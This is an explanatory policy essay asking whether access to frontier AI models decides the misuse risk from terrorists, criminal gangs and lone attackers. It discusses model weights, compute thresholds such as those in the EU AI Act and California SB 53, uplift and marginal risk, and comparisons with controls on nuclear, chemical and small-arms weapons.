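# Non-state actors and the misuse of frontier AI: is access to the most capable systems the key risk variable?

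## Who are the non-state actors, and what counts as access to a frontier model?

A non-state actor is a person or group acting outside any government's command, such as a terrorist group, a criminal gang or a lone attacker. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable at a given date. Examples in late 2026 include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Such models write software, answer graduate-level science questions and work through long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The concern is that a model could let a small group do damage that used to take a military or a large organisation. Kyle Chan sets out this concern in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by American and Chinese participants in a security dialogue, with cyberattacks and biological weapons among the main examples.

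AI companies share the concern, at least on paper. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reports that nearly all the safety policies published by frontier developers set thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and for cyberattacks. Many people go further and argue that the risk depends on who has access to the most capable systems, and that governments should control this access much as they try to keep weapons from armed groups. Whether they are right depends a good deal on who the actors are and what counts as access.

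### Kinds of non-state actor

The companies are vague about which attackers they have in mind. Amazon's policy mentions "a non-subject matter expert", OpenAI's mentions "terrorists" and "professional hackers", and those of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia don't describe an attacker. Magic, a startup that builds coding models, was unusually exact in 2024, describing a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing.

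Zhang proposes scoring attackers on six scales: skill with AI, knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, equipment, money and time. The scales leave out the attacker's aim, which seems a real gap, since someone who wants a ransom will use the same model differently from someone who wants mass death.

Lone attackers usually have little money, but most attacks need little. Zhang cites a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in 2026 dollars. Lone attackers also have nobody else to supply a skill they lack, though not all of them are novices. One of Zhang's hypothetical profiles is a radicalised graduate researcher with training in microbiology, months to spare and the use of a university laboratory, but hardly any money and only a casual user's skill with AI. A model's knowledge of textbook biology would add little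 for this person, but its help with planning might add more.

A criminal gang wants money and usually wants to keep earning it, which gives it a reason to avoid causing a catastrophe that would draw a worldwide police response. It may be five people with rented tools seeking a quick payoff, or a business like Conti, a ransomware group that locked victims' files and demanded payment. Zhang places Conti's campaigns in the range of $1 million to $10 million.

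Terrorist groups use violence for a political or religious end, and their resources vary widely. The attacks of September 11, 2001 cost roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway in 1995, spent about $69 million on its chemical programme. Records of such expensive operations are sparse, as Zhang concedes, so the upper end of the spending range is based on a handful of cases. Size also matters because a group of a hundred or more can divide the work, run several projects in parallel and keep its knowledge when a key member leaves.

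Insurgent forces that hold territory are at the far end of the range. The Islamic State ruled Mosul and Raqqa in the mid-2010s, taxed the residents and sold oil. A force like that has buildings, staff and time, and is more like a weak government than a lone attacker.

Non-state actors are also not always fully separate from governments. Iran has armed and paid Hezbollah in Lebanon for decades without running it as a branch of its own army. Western officials have long accused Russia of leaving ransomware gangs alone so long as they attack foreigners, and one gang, Conti, publicly sided with Russia when it invaded Ukraine in 2022. A proxy or a tolerated gang may get tools from its patron that it could not obtain alone, so a barrier that stops an ordinary criminal may not stop it. In the Brookings collection, Qi Haotian writes that models, data, skilled people and cloud computing all cross borders,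 and that private companies and individual developers often sit between state regulation and non-state use.

### Models, weights and compute

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer. Most of what it can do depends on its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes how developers produce these weights. In pre-training, the most expensive stage, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and the training software adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. This takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. In post-training, developers adapt the model to its intended use and train it to refuse certain requests. A leading model costs hundreds of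 millions of dollars to develop.

Training a model produces a file containing its weights. A model with a trillion weights takes up one or two terabytes at common levels of numerical precision, small enough for a portable drive. Anyone who obtains the file can copy it for almost nothing, and can run and alter the model without paying to train it again. This is why so much of the debate about access focuses on weights.

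Training compute is the total computation used to train a model. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations such as a multiplication. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. Inference compute is the computation used to run a model after training. It has become more important because many recent models write out many intermediate steps before they answer, and more steps often produce better answers.

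Public debate tends to equate the largest models with the most capable ones, and so do some laws. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists the main thresholds. The European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Grok 4 used fifty times that amount. A 2023 American executive order required reports on models above 10²⁶ FLOP, until President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Training compute appeals to regulators because developers can calculate it before anyone tests the model, and more compute does tend to produce a better model.

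A more capable model can take less compute to train than a weaker one. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks, including coding and search. The reason is better post-training. Most earlier language models had used about a hundred times more compute in pre-training than in post-training. From about September 2024, new post-training techniques let developers cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold for the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training matched what had previously taken $200 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. These are rough estimates, and they cover only the final training run, not the experiments before it.

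The evidence from late 2026 points the same way, though less firmly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at the top of the institute's capability index, while the largest known training run is still Grok 4's. A developer that doesn't disclose its compute can't appear in the ranking of training runs, so the mismatch may partly reflect secrecy. Even so, a rule that restricts the largest models could miss a smaller, more capable one. *Beyond Training* cites four ways to reach frontier capability while staying below a compute threshold: training a smaller model further, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and using large amounts of compute for inference.

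Inference compute matters for non-state actors in particular because it makes a model's ability depend partly on its user's budget. A well-funded gang and an individual with little money don't have quite the same capability, even with the same model. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that no single test score, taken at a single budget, can fully describe what a frontier model can do. Some tasks barely respond to extra compute, and very long runs can even hurt performance. On hacking tasks, however, the UK AI Security Institute found that larger budgets went with higher success rates, as Zhang reports.

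### Levels of access

Someone outside the company can get at a model in several ways. The table runs roughly from least access to most.

| Level of access | What the user can do | What the developer can still see, refuse or revoke |
|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | Ask questions and set tasks inside the developer's own application | Can monitor conversations, block requests and close the account |
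| Programming interface (API) | Send requests from the user's own software, by the thousand if need be, and build products or agents on the model | Can monitor requests and answers, though not what the software does with them; can limit or cut off use |
| Vetted-customer programme | Use a stronger model, or one with looser restrictions, after a check on identity or purpose | Knows who the customer is, and keeps the controls above |
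| Fine-tuning service | Train the model further on chosen examples without receiving the weights | Can inspect the examples, reject them, monitor later use and withdraw the altered model |
| Downloaded weights | Run the model on private or rented machines, alter it and pass on copies | Sees nothing of private use; cannot block a request or recall a copy |
| Stolen weights | The same, with a model that the developer meant to keep private | The same, and may not know about the theft |

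The first four rows describe closed models, whose weights stay with the developer. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People often call these models "open source", although most developers who release weights keep back the training data and training code, so outsiders can alter the model but not rebuild it from scratch.

The main divide in the table is between the fourth and fifth rows, because most safeguards are lost when someone downloads a model. Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help: trained refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans. Only the trained refusals are part of the weights, and a user with modest skills can often train them away. The others are part of the developer's service. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) uses Toby Shevlane's term "structured access" for cases where the developer keeps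 control of the interface and so can enforce rules, monitor use and revoke access. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the divide is less sharp than it looks, because customers of fine-tuning services have sometimes overridden the refusals of closed models too.

A licence is a poor substitute for these controls. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites reports that Chinese military users had adapted Meta's open-weight models even though the licence forbade it.

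Even a single company usually offers several kinds of access to a model. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedures for Model Access Decisions* (2024) gives the example of a developer that hands the weights to a government safety institute, offers fine-tuning to trusted researchers and gives the public a chat window. Access can also widen over time. The Chinese company Z.AI let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then opened it to a broader set of users through an API, and published the weights last. A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can undo the release.

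Someone who has the model file may still be unable to use it well. The largest open-weight models take substantial computing and expertise to run and modify, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk from them to come mostly from well-resourced actors. But they rightly add that a professional team can strip out the safeguards once and publish the result, which a far less skilled person can then use. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) makes a similar point about cost. If ability comes increasingly from inference compute, a thief or downloader still has to pay for every run, which is a serious obstacle to running thousands of copies but a much smaller one to running a few long sessions.

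Theft matters because closed models are, on average, more capable than open-weight ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates their lead at under a year. It states that no confirmed, public case of stolen weights was known as of December 2025, but expresses doubt that AI data centres could withstand the best-resourced attackers. Few non-state actors have such resources, though they could still obtain the weights if someone else stole and leaked them.

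### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is how much better someone performs a harmful task with an AI model than with the tools they would otherwise use. To take a harmless example, imagine that ten novices each have an afternoon to fix a stalled car engine. If two of them succeed using a search engine and repair videos, but five succeed when they can question an AI model as they work, the uplift is three extra repairs per ten novices.

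The figure depends on those people and that task as much as on the model. If professional mechanics worked on the same engines, nine in ten would succeed without help, leaving almost no room to improve their success rate, although the model may help them finish sooner. Without spanners, the uplift may vanish for everyone, because people can't loosen the bolts with advice alone.

Marginal risk is the risk a model's release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already create. Suppose six in ten novices succeed with a newly released model, compared with five in ten using an existing model and two in ten using a search engine. The new model's uplift is four in ten over the search engine, but its release adds only one in ten over the existing model. Both figures are correct, so someone could choose the larger to make the release look alarming or the smaller to make it look trivial.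 The smaller figure can also mislead because small increases add up. Four successive releases that each added one success in ten would raise the rate from five in ten to nine, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that real risks can accumulate slowly in the same way.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor and Bommasani, 2024) presents a framework for measuring the marginal risk of open-weight models. It concluded that the research at the time was insufficient to determine that risk for threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also found that studies disagreed partly because they examined different parts of the problem under different assumptions. Zhang attributes a similar confusion to differing assumptions about the attacker. Two laboratories can both report the uplift from a model when one has tested undergraduates and the other trained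 virologists, so their results are measured against different baselines.

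## Why is access treated as the variable that decides the risk?

Measuring uplift shows how much a model helps one kind of user with one task. The case for restricting access makes a much bigger claim, and one of its clearest statements comes from an opponent. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, breaks the usual reasoning into five steps:

1. AI is becoming more capable, including at coding and scientific research.
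2. At some point these abilities could make it much easier to cause mass harm, for example by hacking critical infrastructure or releasing a new biological weapon.
3. Enough people want to cause such harm that some of them will try.
4. Society can't reliably prevent these attacks at present, and even one could kill thousands or millions of people.
5. The only way to manage the risk is therefore strict nonproliferation, a policy of preventing the dangerous capability from spreading to new holders.

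Toner accepts the first four and rejects the last, which does not follow from them. Someone could agree that the danger is serious and still prefer to put the effort into vaccines, sturdier power grids or police work. To conclude that nonproliferation is the only answer, one must also believe that it would work and that the alternatives would fall short without it. Most of the disagreement is about those two beliefs.

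### The case for the premises

It isn't obvious that more capable AI favours attackers, because the same abilities help defenders. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that attackers usually have the advantage where the stakes are highest. They point out that a pathogen can spread long before anyone develops a treatment. Operators of power and water systems may leave a software flaw unfixed for years, because they can't interrupt the service or because the software's maker has gone out of business. They concede that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, is easier to defend, so even on their account the attacker's advantage depends on the target.

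They think technology that favours defenders should spread widely, and that governments should limit technology that favours attackers only when the possible harm is catastrophic. They call the cases in between debatable. A model that only helps fraudsters write better emails would probably be one of these.

Hendrycks and colleagues cite Aum Shinrikyo, whose subway attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000, as evidence that some groups want mass harm. They believe that a similar group with AI assistance could do far worse. The case is good evidence of motive but weaker evidence about AI, since it supports their conclusion only if what Aum lacked was the kind of knowledge that a model can supply.

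The claim that one successful attack could be catastrophic is strongest for biology. A pathogen copies itself, so a small release could grow into a pandemic, whereas a chemical attack harms only the people exposed to the chemical that was released.

### What restriction would involve

Hendrycks and colleagues expect governments to restrain one another by threatening sabotage. They don't expect threats to work on terrorists, who are less predictable, so they focus on terrorists' capabilities rather than their intentions. Their nonproliferation chapter borrows heavily from controls on weapons of mass destruction and has three pillars.

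Compute security means knowing where advanced AI chips are and keeping them from smugglers. Sellers would apply for a licence naming the chips and the recipient, owners would report any resale or move, and inspectors would check the chips' locations against the records. The chips could also report their rough location and shut down if they were moved across a border without permission.

Information security means protecting model weights and research ideas. Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to withstand well-resourced terrorist groups and ideologically motivated insiders, but not the most capable governments, because defending against those governments could take years and drive away foreign researchers the companies need. They worry more about companies publishing weights than about a superpower stealing them, and propose an international agreement against releasing the weights of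 any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

AI security covers the safeguards on models that the public can use. These include refusals, filters and "circuit breakers", which are mechanisms inside a model that interrupt it when it starts processing weapons-related material. Companies would check the identity of customers, such as virologists, who need riskier abilities, and could then relax the restrictions for them. Governments would test the safeguards, and developers would bear part of the liability if someone used their model to cause serious harm.

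As this last pillar shows, "access" in this debate can mean use of a frontier model or use of its dangerous abilities. Almost anyone can already use a frontier model. Kyle Chan observes in the Brookings collection that a few hundred dollars buys the use of models that reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Supporters of nonproliferation mostly want to keep attackers from the dangerous abilities, not to take these models away from the public. The developer of a closed model can withhold those abilities from some customers, but generally can't do so once a model has been downloaded.

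### Where the argument came from

People worried about small groups using destructive technology before today's chatbots existed. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom argues that if bombs had been easy to make, many cities would have been destroyed, because a large enough population will always include someone willing to do it out of hatred, delusion, greed or curiosity.

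Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. They are a danger only if some of them are also "empowered actors", people who have the means to do it. A technology can therefore increase the danger by giving more of the apocalyptic residual the means, without changing anyone's motives.

How easy an attack must be before it threatens civilisation depends on how much damage it does. Bostrom compares two technologies that would each take five semi-skilled people a year to use. If the technology produces one small, bulky nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If it produces a pathogen that can kill billions from a single release, one successful team is enough to devastate civilisation. He defines such devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in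 global output that lasts over a decade.

Bostrom's remedies go well beyond restricting access. He doubts that anyone could halt technological development or rid the world of dangerous motives, so he looks instead to much stronger policing and global governance. He thinks a general defence against dangerous inventions would require constant worldwide surveillance. For partial protection in biology, however, he suggests that a few closely monitored companies could sell DNA synthesis as a service instead of letting anyone buy the machine. This is very similar to the argument for offering AI models through an API and keeping the weights private.

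He leaves open whether the world is vulnerable in this way. The economist Robin Hanson was more sceptical. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing that small groups were becoming more destructive, whether with guns, germs, planes or computer hacking. He also warned against making policy around unlikely, extreme cases. The lack of a documented trend is a fair objection to the claim that the danger has been rising for decades. It is a weaker objection to a forecast about a new technology, though it means the forecast has no historical record to support it.

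Other researchers had already applied similar reasoning to AI. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues, argued that AI would make attacks cheaper and so allow more people to attack more targets. Among other measures, it suggested exploring central access to sensitive systems. In 2023 *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, shifted the focus to the most capable general-purpose models. It argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse after deployment, and that models can spread quickly. To address these risks, it proposed supervising the companies that develop such models through safety standards, reporting to regulators and possibly licences.

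### Risk as a product

Bostrom's overlap can be turned into a rough formula:

**expected harm per year = would-be attackers × share with access × share who try × chance of success × damage per success**

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the world has 10,000 would-be attackers and half of them have access to a useful model. One in a hundred of those with access tries something in a given year, and one attempt in a thousand succeeds. Then:

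10,000 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.05 successes a year

That is one success every twenty years on average. If each success kills 1,000 people, the expected toll is 50 deaths a year. If each kills a million, it is 50,000 a year with every other number unchanged, which is why so much of the argument depends on the possibility of catastrophe.

Policymakers probably settle on access because it looks easier to control than the other terms in this formula. Governments have long tried to reduce the number of people who want to commit mass murder, with mixed results. Deterrence may lower the share who try, but it works badly on people who expect to die. The chance of success tends to rise as models improve, and developers can't easily prevent this without losing the capabilities that make models useful in medicine and software. Limiting the damage takes vaccines, repairs and emergency planning across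 whole societies. Access, by contrast, seems to run through a handful of companies that already use accounts and filters and can cut people off.

If a better model makes every attempt ten times as likely to succeed, successes rise from 0.05 to 0.5 a year. Whether a tenfold cut in access would cancel out this increase depends on who still has access.

| Illustrative case | People with access | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Successes a year |
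|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting point | 5,000 | 50 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Better model, same access | 5,000 | 50 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Access cut tenfold at random | 500 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Cut leaves the 500 who had caused half of all successes | 500 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Cut leaves the 500 who had caused every success | 500 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The cut in access cancels the rise only if the people who keep access are no more capable than those who lose it. In the bottom row, the policy shuts out nine in ten attackers without reducing the risk. Real barriers seem likely to leave access with the more capable attackers, because people with money, technical skill or a friendly government have more ways around them.

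A barrier can also leave the risk lower than it was before the new model. Suppose the skilled 500 had caused half of the original successes, and the new model helps only novices. Without any restriction, successes again reach 0.5 a year. A barrier that stops all the novices brings the figure down to 0.025, half of where it started. Whether restriction is worthwhile therefore depends a great deal on whose chances the model improves, which an average uplift figure can hide.

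The formula also leaves out people who attack without the model. Suppose one in 2,000 of their attempts succeeds, half the rate for users at the starting point. The 5,000 would-be attackers without access then add 0.025 successes a year, for a total of 0.075. Taking the model away from everybody would remove only the uplift, so the total would fall by a third, to 0.05.

The terms are also not fully independent. Bostrom expects that one spectacular attack would give more people the idea, which would raise the share who try. Multiplying fixed numbers misses this effect, so the formula is better for finding hidden assumptions than for predicting deaths.

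### How model size entered the argument

A regulator who wants to watch the most capable models needs a way to identify them, preferably before release. Training compute came into the argument through scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's errors shrink as its training compute grows. Hendrycks and colleagues call compute a core determinant of AI capability and cite a correlation of over 95% between training compute and performance on standard tests. Their chart covers a thousandfold range, from about 10²² to 10²⁵ FLOP. A correlation can be very strong over such a wide range and still be a poor guide to which of two models with similar training compute is better.

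Compute also looked unusually easy to govern. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four reasons: large amounts of it can be detected, governments can exclude people from it, it can be measured, and few companies supply it. If the biggest training runs produced the most capable models, regulators could expect new dangers to appear in those models first. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* made that case when GPT-4 was still a leading model, though it acknowledged that smaller models sometimes beat larger ones.

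The European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP rests on this reasoning, but the European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds and can amend the threshold under Article 51 of the AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. According to a recital to the act, also on Mishcon de Reya's site, the threshold should change as algorithms and hardware improve, and regulators should supplement it with tests of models' abilities.

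California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers that also have over $500 million in annual revenue must disclose how they manage the risks, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. However, the legislature warned that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, in a finding that appears in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

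Both thresholds determine which developers have extra duties, not who may use a model. The European duties include protecting the model against cyberattack, which is relevant to theft. People who cite these laws as precedents for restricting access to large models slightly overstate what the laws do.

A fixed threshold also captures more models every year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that developers would train 103 to 306 models above the EU threshold by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. Their median for a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP was 81. At those numbers, a threshold that once covered only frontier models would cover a large part of the industry.

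### The dispute over compute thresholds

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker called the thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail. She wrote that no government had justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over another number, and that researchers were bad at predicting which abilities would emerge at which scale. She also wrote that better data and training methods were letting small models overtake large ones. For example, Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters (weights), outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion.

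That example compares parameters, not training compute. A small model trained on a great deal of text can take more compute than a larger one trained on little. Hooker's broader point still holds, since better methods do change what a given amount of compute can achieve. Her complaint that no deployed model had reached the American threshold of 10²⁶ was true in 2024, but Grok 4 has since passed it. She recommended a threshold that moves with each year's models, along with an index that combines several measures of risk.

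Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, replied that Hooker had misjudged what the thresholds were for. They agree that compute is a very crude proxy for risk. Compute correlates with an AI model's errors, errors with its abilities, and abilities with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. In a simple linear model, if each correlation were 0.8, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5.

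Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler therefore want regulators to use compute as an initial filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, then test those models before deciding what precautions to require. Compute works as a filter because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing trade secrets. It also spares small companies, because large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a run of 10²⁶ operations cost about $70 million, and a run a tenth that size about $7 million.

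This is a good defence of a filter, but some of their assumptions are now out of date. They advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total. Newer post-training methods have changed how much ability a given pre-training run yields, and California counts later training too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also points to distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another and reaches comparable ability with much less compute. Heavy use of inference compute is even harder to fit into a threshold because, as *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* explains, the threshold would then have to depend on how people use the model.

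Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the most advanced systems from those aimed at a set level of ability, which she calls a fixed-capability target. Preventing terrorism has a fixed-capability target. A model that can help a novice cause a disaster remains just as dangerous after better models exist, and by then a model like it will probably be cheaper to train. Compute may still help a regulator predict where an ability will appear first, but it's much less useful for tracking how that ability spreads.

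### How much depends on the model

Qi Haotian, writing in the Brookings collection, objects to treating AI risk as a single quantity that rises with capability. He names five interacting factors: the uplift a model gives, the speed and scale of automated harm, the difficulty of tracing an attacker, the link between AI and sensitive fields such as biology, and weak regulation or policing. He argues that AI tools for biological design become most dangerous where laboratories lack oversight, materials cross borders easily and practical know-how circulates online. He expects the worst risks where networks of actors operate under fragmented regulation, rather than at the frontier of technical capability.

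Much of this fits the formula above. Because the terms multiply, halving any one of them halves the result, so if tighter laboratory oversight halved the chance of success, it would reduce the risk as much as halving access. Qi's view therefore undermines the claim that restricting access is the only answer, but doesn't show that it's a bad one. He is probably too quick to discount the technical edge, because a sufficiently capable model might help an attacker get past the practical obstacles he wants governments to strengthen.

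In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised a related objection. They argued that, with a few exceptions, nobody can judge whether a model is safe without knowing the context in which people will use it. A phishing email, for example, is usually an ordinary message asking someone to click on a link. The harmful content is on the linked page, which the model has no access to, so a developer could stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. They saw the same difficulty in biology, where most of an attacker's questions would look like any other researcher's. They concluded that the main defences must sit outside the model, for instance in email scanners.

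*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply from the same year, accepted many of these points but rejected the blanket rule. It argued that some measures make sense for the model itself and others for how it is used, and that choosing between them takes case-by-case judgement. That seems right, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make an exception for sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used.

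One implication of their argument helps the other side. If a company can tell little about a person from a request, it may need to find out who that person is, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose for virologists. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to this when they discuss closed models. An analyst who can review hundreds of requests from one account is much more likely to spot an attacker than a model that must judge each request as it arrives, and the prospect of suspension or prosecution may deter some people. In the formula, that deterrence lowers the share who try, even among people who keep their access.

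## How far does the comparison with weapons hold?

People who want to restrict access to frontier models often compare AI with weapons, usually nuclear ones. Some liken a model's weights to a finished bomb, while others liken AI chips to the uranium that goes into one. These two comparisons have different strengths, and both differ from a third, about guarding research secrets from rival governments.

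### Who makes the comparison

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has compared open-sourcing large AI models to making nuclear weapons widely available. In a 2023 argument with Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, he sarcastically proposed open-sourcing nuclear weapons too (Benzinga, *'Let's Open Source Nuclear Weapons Too'*). At a Toronto conference in February 2024, he said that open-sourcing big models was "like being able to buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack", an American electronics chain. *AI can't be slowed down, Hinton says* (Balakrishnan and McIntyre, 2024) reports that he had given up on slowing AI development and instead wanted regulators to stop companies from opening up large models.

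Hinton's reason was that criminals could fine-tune a released model for their own purposes. Buntz (2024) points out in *The Godfather of AI weighs in on engineering controls for superintelligent AI* that most cybercrime groups could never pay for the training themselves. Hinton's analogy is strongest here, because training is the hard step, much as enriching uranium is for a bomb, and a release gives the result to people who couldn't have produced it themselves. But a finished bomb needs nothing more, whereas someone planning a biological attack with a model's help still needs materials, equipment and skill. The analogy fits hacking better, because the attack is itself software.

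In March 2024, Marc Andreessen accused Vinod Khosla, a fellow investor and an early backer of OpenAI, of lobbying to ban open-source AI. Khosla replied on X, "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?" and added that AI mattered more for national security. He was thinking about China, not terrorists. *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker* (Confino, 2024) reproduces the exchange.

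Andreessen, whose own position was that "AI isn't nukes, it's math", responded by taking the comparison literally. If AI was like atomic technology in 1943, he wrote, OpenAI ought to have strict vetting, constant internal surveillance and armed guards. He thought its real security was so poor that Chinese spies could get in by bribing the cleaners. On that premise, he concluded that the government must nationalise the company at once, but *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the ‘security equivalent of swiss cheese’* (Hetzner, 2024) makes clear that he was mocking the comparison and didn't want nationalisation.

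The slogan is weak because the physics of a bomb is maths too, and bombs have stayed scarce because the material is scarce. The parody is a better argument. Anyone who thinks a model's weights are as dangerous as a bomb should want them guarded as closely as one, yet even Hendrycks and colleagues consider it implausible to secure weights against the strongest governments.

Hendrycks and colleagues develop the comparison furthest, and they apply it mainly to chips. They want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". They argue that both take an intricate industrial process to make, and that the amount of compute largely determines what a model can do, just as the amount of fissile material influences a bomb's yield. The second parallel is rather loose. A bomb with half the minimum material its design requires won't produce a nuclear explosion, but a developer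 with half the chips can often get the same compute by training for twice as long.

### How governments keep weapons from non-state groups

Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain a nuclear explosion. Weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90%, which takes a plant with thousands of centrifuges. The other main bomb material, plutonium, comes from nuclear reactors. A terrorist group could hardly build either kind of facility in secret, so its best hope would be to steal or buy material from a government.

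Nuclear controls rely heavily on accounting. Governments declare what they hold, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) weigh and sample it, seal containers, install cameras and look for gaps in the records. The agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as roughly enough for a bomb. Exporting countries coordinate their rules through the Nuclear Suppliers Group. After the Soviet collapse left uranium and chemical weapons poorly secured, the United States set up the Nunn–Lugar programme to help Russia contain them.

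As far as anyone knows, no non-state group has built a nuclear weapon. Hendrycks and colleagues partly credit export controls for the rarity of such catastrophes. That is probably right, though it's hard to separate the effect of the controls from the difficulty of building a bomb and the small number of groups that have tried.

The main legal rule aimed specifically at non-state groups is the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)*. It forbids governments from giving any support to non-state actors that try to develop, acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Governments must also outlaw such activity and maintain domestic controls to prevent the weapons from spreading. The resolution binds every state, while most treaties bind only the countries that join them. According to Chatham House, a London research institute, the Council could impose binding rules because it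 had declared the spread of these weapons a threat to international peace.

The resolution also covers "related materials", which include equipment and technology that someone could use to design or produce the weapons. However, the UN Security Council's definition includes only items that appear in a relevant treaty or on a national control list. An AI model that could help design a pathogen would apparently fall outside the resolution until a government or a treaty listed it.

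The Council acted soon after investigators exposed the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist who had sold centrifuge technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The sales did serious damage, but the buyers still needed years and a government's resources to produce bomb material. Leaked model weights are different because they are already a finished product.

Controls on chemical weapons are harder to enforce because many ingredients have ordinary industrial uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires governments to declare listed chemicals and accept inspections, and the Australia Group, an informal group of countries, harmonises export rules for both chemical and biological materials. Aum Shinrikyo bought its chemicals through front companies before the convention took effect in 1997.

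Counting the material makes little sense for pathogens because they multiply, and many also occur in nature. Governments instead license the laboratories that hold the most dangerous ones and restrict who may work there. The treaty that bans biological weapons has no inspectorate comparable to the IAEA.

Controls have worked least well on small arms. Factories in dozens of countries make them, civilians own hundreds of millions, and a rifle can last for decades. When Muammar Gaddafi's government fell in 2011, looted Libyan weapons reached armed groups across the Sahel. Yet Britain and Japan have strict gun laws and very few shootings, which suggests that imperfect national controls can still save many lives even when guns are abundant worldwide. But both countries can search luggage for guns at the border, and such searches do little to stop the spread of an AI model's files.

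### Six tests

The table compares AI with four technologies that governments have tried to control. Encryption software scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it.

| Test | Nuclear material | Pathogens | Small arms | Encryption software | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical bottleneck | Strong: enrichment plants and reactors | Partial: samples, equipment and skill | Weak: many factories and vast stocks | None beyond an ordinary computer | Strong for training; weaker for running a model |
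| Cost of copying | High: producers must make every kilogram | Low for a skilled holder | Moderate: someone must make each gun | Almost nothing | Almost nothing for weights; high for chips |
| Detectability | Good for large plants, poorer for small hidden quantities | Poor | Poor after sale | Very poor | Good for large data centres, very poor for private copies |
| Civilian use | Power and medicine, under licence | Research and vaccines | Hunting, sport and protection | Banking, shopping and private messages | Most kinds of office and scientific work |
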